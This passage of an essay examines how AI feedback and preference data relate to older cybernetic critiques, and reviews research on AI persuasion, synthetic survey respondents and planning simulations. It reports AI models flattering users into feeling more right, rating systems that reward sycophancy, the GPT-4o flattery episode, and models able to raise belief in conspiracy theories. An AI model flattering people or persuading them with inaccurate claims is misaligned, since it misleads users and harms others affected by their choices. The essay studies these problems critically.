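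The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering model or a more critical one. Those who talked to the flattering model gave 25 per cent higher ratings of how right they were, and were 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the quality of its answers about 9 per cent higher and were more willing to use it again.

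Training on those ratings would reward the model for changing users' minds in a way that made them more satisfied with it. But each person had only one conversation, so the experiment cannot show whether people's taste for flattery grows over months of use.

Experiments on political persuasion have had mixed results on how far AI can change opinions. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in the United Kingdom to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation, typically 14 minutes long. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted opinions by 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated subject did. AI models shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. In another experiment,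 AI raised more than three times as much for charity as professional fundraisers did.

The models' advantage seems to come from how much information they supply. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers restricted a model to messages of human length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than the debaters, who had been coached by then. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants were poor at telling them apart.

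Among participants who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot secretly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, which moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 21 points.

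Both studies find that a focused conversation can change minds, at least for a while. They differ on how much this matters because one assigned people to have such a conversation, while in the other the topic mostly had to come up on its own. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates receiving a message from accepting it. AI is very good at getting people to accept a message, but a chatbot cannot make its users engage with an argument about, for example, tax.

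Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence outside experiments that AI is swaying people on a large scale. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also thinks that real influence may be harder to achieve than the experiments suggest. Still, *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (CBS News, 2026) describes American campaigns that text voters with AI to hear from more of them, and sometimes to persuade them. When a campaign does both in one conversation, it cannot easily tell whether a voter already held an opinion or was persuaded of it by the AI.

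Changing someone's mind can be legitimate, since people who learn they were mistaken ought to want different things as a result. Elster's public forum was supposed to change people's preferences, and Simon distinguishes persuasion, which offers reasons people can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI instructed to supply facts and counterarguments, but not to persuade, still reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by 11.6 points.

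In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that models could raise belief in a conspiracy theory as well as lower it. Instructing the models to provide only accurate information greatly weakened the harmful effect. So whether a model informs or misleads people depends heavily on who trains and instructs it. An earlier study of chatbots and political views, reported by LSE, found that training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more convincing.

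### Keeping a person's preferences within limits

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose that developers stop treating preferences as a fixed target. They divide a person's preferences into layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and commitments to lasting values. In their model, each step of an interaction changes the outside world and the person's preferences and beliefs together. The change depends on what the AI does and how the product presents it. An AI system would try to improve the person's well-being while following rules about how it may change them.

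One rule limits influence. The developer compares a person's expected preferences under the AI system with those under some baseline, such as hardly intervening at all. If Δ(t) is the gap between the two at time t, the system must satisfy

Σ Δ(t) ≤ B and Δ(t) ≤ δ for every t.

Suppose a video app shifts a viewer's taste towards short clips by 2 points on some scale and the shift lasts. If the total budget B is 100, the app uses it up after 50 weeks, even if the viewer's taste stopped changing after the first week. Kanwal and Tran intend δ to limit how fast preferences change, but as written it limits the size of the gap, however slowly the gap opened.

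Another rule requires people to endorse the whole interaction when they look back on it. They judge it by the preferences they have at the end, so a system could satisfy the rule by turning them into people who approve of what it did. The limit on influence is supposed to prevent this, but whether it does depends heavily on the choice of baseline. For teaching, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing the AI with a human tutor, because teaching is supposed to change pupils.

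The proposal addresses the old criticism more seriously than ordinary RLHF does, but it does so with another control system, which has to estimate people's inner states from their behaviour. Kanwal and Tran accept that someone still has to decide which changes count as improvements. Their formulas make that decision visible, but a developer who adopts them will still make it unless someone else has the power to.

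### Whose preferences are in the data

In 1948 Herbert Blumer complained that polls treat society as a collection of separate individuals and ignore the groups through which people act. AI training data often represent society less well than those polls did, because pollsters at least tried to draw a representative sample.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared three well-known collections of human choices between AI answers. They used software to assess how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. These assessments matched those of human judges about 92 per cent of the time. The table shows how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer.

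| Collection | Who chose | All claims | False claims about moral or personal matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers imagining they had written the request | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators from five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

A model trained on the Chatbot Arena choices would learn to side with a user who is wrong about a quarrel, while one trained on Community Alignment would, if anything, learn the opposite. The collections differ in their requests and instructions as well as their people, so the table does not show that nationality or pay explains the gap. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who write a request and then judge the answers may favour those that share their mistakes. The high figure for Chatbot Arena is consistent with this explanation.

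The researchers recommend more representative groups of annotators, which would help, but Blumer's objection applied even to a perfect sample. Organised groups hardly matter when someone asks a chatbot for a recipe, and individual preferences are the right thing to learn. But groups matter when the developer decides how a chatbot should discuss a strike. A nurses' union and a hospital association have members to consult and positions to defend, and they can't do either by having a few members rank answers.

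Some researchers have tried replacing survey respondents with language models, which separates opinions from people even further. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a model. It predicted their answers to a standard social survey 85 per cent as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. This is much better than Simulmatics could do with 480 types of voter, but the model had a two-hour interview with each person to draw on.

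Models do worse when they have only a demographic description. James Bisbee and colleagues, in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), asked ChatGPT to answer as Americans of various ages, races and parties. The average answers were close to those in a real survey, but individual answers varied less than those of real respondents, and the results changed with the wording of the instructions. A developer who relied on them would underestimate how much people disagree.

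Both studies used models that are now out of date, and newer ones may predict better. That would make simulated respondents more useful for pretesting a question or spotting a likely objection, but it would not make them a public, for the reason Blumer gave about accurate polls. A simulated nurse cannot join a union, tell the pollster that it's the wrong question, or vote against a government that ignored her.

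### A thumb down and the reasons for it

Beer's Cyberfolk dial could have shown a minister that viewers were unhappy, but not why. The thumbs-down button has the same limitation. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but it doesn't show whether the answer was false, rude or merely unwelcome.

*Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) suggests that this helps to explain sycophancy. People mark answers down for being wrong and for making them uncomfortable, and a single score combines the two. A model that corrects a user's mistake may therefore lose points for the discomfort. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of data can solve this, because a choice between two answers doesn't record whether the chosen one was better or more agreeable.

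That is true of choices alone, but it underestimates what developers can do with them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues separated justified from unjustified agreement by having software check the user's claim. A developer could use such labels to rebalance the data before training. Users can also type complaints, and a language model can read millions of them, which no machine available to Beer could do. This ability is the strongest reason to think the old criticism has weakened.

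Written principles, such as those in Collective Constitutional AI, also give a model more information than a score does, but the developer still has to turn the words into a reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this step. From a list of 3,602 values, they picked 20 that seemed likely to make an AI judge reward flattery, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They trained a small model with judges that emphasised these values and compared it with versions whose judges were told to suppress them. Emphasising the values raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points.

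The effect is modest, and values picked at random had effects in both directions. Still, hardly anyone would vote against empathy, and a public that endorsed it as a principle might get a more flattering chatbot than it expected. Principles can also fail because nobody tests whether a model follows them. OpenAI's Model Spec already included a rule against sycophancy when the company released the GPT-4o update, but OpenAI had not tested the new version for compliance with that rule before the release.

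Discussion tools such as the Habermas Machine go further, since people can object to a draft and see a revision. This addresses the criticism for the groups that use them, but an ordinary user who presses a feedback button gets no reply and never learns how the developer interpreted it.

### Who may decide

Three of the older criticisms apply to AI with little change. Patrick Rivett asked who controls the controller, Werner Ulrich pointed out that a control system's purposes have to come from outside it, and John Adams objected that Beer wrote as if a divided country agreed on its objectives.

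OpenAI decided which signals to combine, how much each should count and which test results to believe. In explaining its mistake, it wrote that "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly". This describes its position honestly, and a company should take responsibility for the products it sells. But it also means that users' ratings have no authority of their own. The company can use them as evidence or set them aside, just as the designers in Coyne's account can overrule annotators.

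The public has no more authority in Collective Constitutional AI or in OpenAI's consultations on its Model Spec. Neither obliges the company to keep a rule the public supports or lets the public put a new question on the agenda against the company's wishes.

OpenAI reversed its GPT-4o update within days after users complained, so complaints can have an effect. But this was not an appeal, because the company that released the update also heard the complaints and decided how to respond.

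Companies can choose to bind themselves. In 2020 Meta set up an Oversight Board and promised to follow its rulings on whether particular posts should stay on its platforms, but kept control of its general policies. A similar board for AI could hear complaints that a model had broken its developer's published rules. It would not decide whether the rules themselves were right, which was the question Ulrich cared about.

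The stakes rise as models become more powerful. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that companies that build persuasive AI could influence many public disputes by deciding which positions their models argue for, even if everyone had equal access to the models.

In November 2026 AI companies' leaders argued in public about whether people should hand decisions to AI. *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Axios, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, give decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang of Meta argued for keeping humans in charge. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reported that Dario Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering free will, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. Axios stood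 by its report. Either way, a promise to keep humans in charge does not settle which humans would be in charge, and the executives of three companies are only a few of the possible people.

### Faster machines and Hayek's remaining objection

Critics complained that Cybersyn's figures reached officials several days late and that a single overloaded computer processed them. This criticism hardly applies to AI. OpenAI found and removed a fault in a product with hundreds of millions of users in less time than Cybersyn sometimes needed to process a factory's production figures.

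Delay still matters for harms that build up slowly. A user rates an answer within seconds, but may take months to discover that bad advice has damaged a friendship. In its first account of the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI blamed too much reliance on short-term feedback, and it said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. Long-term feedback has the problem of lag that Karl Deutsch described, since the company may have replaced the model several times before the feedback arrives.

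Faster computers have also weakened the claim that nobody could do the calculations for a planned economy. Suppose that making a unit of steel takes 0.2 units of electricity, and making a unit of electricity takes 0.1 units of steel. To supply 98 units of steel to consumers, the economy has to produce 100, because it also needs 20 units of electricity, and the power stations use up the other 2 units of steel. The economist Wassily Leontief wrote such problems as

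x = Ax + d,

where x is total output, d is what final users want and A is a table of how much each industry needs from every other. A computer can now solve this for a very large number of industries.

*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) examines a simulation that compares a planner of this kind with markets. Each simulated economy has 150 industries, ten regions and 140 firms. The planner receives inaccurate reports of demand and calculates output from the table, while firms in the market adjust production as prices change. A score combines eleven kinds of failure, such as unmet needs, inequality, pollution and administrative cost, and a lower score is better.

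| | Average score in ten simulated economies |
|---|---|
| Planner | 0.10 |
| Market | 0.31 |
| Market with extra trading and insurance against risk | 0.27 |

The planner also won in five further economies, and in five cases where a search program looked for conditions that would make it lose.

Fernández Salguero gives good reasons not to take this as evidence that planning works better. The planner knows the table of inputs, while the market's firms do not use it or have to buy their inputs. In a typical simulated economy, about 41 per cent of industries have no firms, so the market could hardly have met demand there. The program also assumes that the planner never violates people's rights. The simulation does show that the arithmetic is no obstacle, at least at this size.

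Hayek would not have been surprised, since he said the problem would be one of logic if somebody had all the facts. The simulation supplies most of those facts in advance. In a real economy, somebody has to find out that a steelworks could use just 0.15 units of electricity with a different furnace, and the person most likely to know works there. The simulation represents innovation only through points an economy can lose for missing it, so neither its planner nor its firms ever discover a new way to make anything.

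It includes a test of whether people gain by exaggerating their needs to the planner. Those who exaggerated lost on average, because the program's penalties outweighed their gains. But the test covered only one pattern of exaggeration and one set of penalties, and Campbell's examples suggest that people would look for other ways to exaggerate.

Hayek's argument also helps explain why AI companies want ratings from users as well as from paid annotators. Someone who asks a chatbot how to mend a loom is Hayek's "man on the spot", who knows which part is broken and whether the advice worked, while an annotator in another country can only judge whether the advice sounds right. But a thumbs-up conveys almost none of what the user knows. A model that remembered its users would have more of this information, but it might also flatter them more, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues found when they gave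 models a user's profile.

### When the controller is a company

*Qué Pasa*'s charge of government control by computer mostly does not apply to today's chatbots, because companies run them. OpenAI cannot arrest anyone, and a customer who dislikes ChatGPT can switch to a rival product, while a Chilean factory manager could not choose a different ministry.

A government could still misuse the same tools. Hackenburg and colleagues list nation states among the actors with the resources to use persuasive AI most effectively. A state that controlled a popular model could do what Dominique Dubarle imagined, without most people noticing. Wiener's version of the worry covers both cases, because it was about any group that controlled such machines.

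Being able to leave protects users, so "tyranny" is a poor description of a company with competitors. This protection works best against faults that users notice and dislike. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred the model that told them they were right, and were more willing to use it again. If other customers behave the same way, a company that makes its chatbot more candid may lose them to one that does not.

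Citizens can also vote a government out, and in many countries they can ask a court to review its decisions. Customers lack these rights against a company. A person whom a chatbot has misled about a family quarrel can close their account, but that gives them no say in how the company trains the next model. It also doesn't help the relative on the other side of the quarrel, who may never have used the product.
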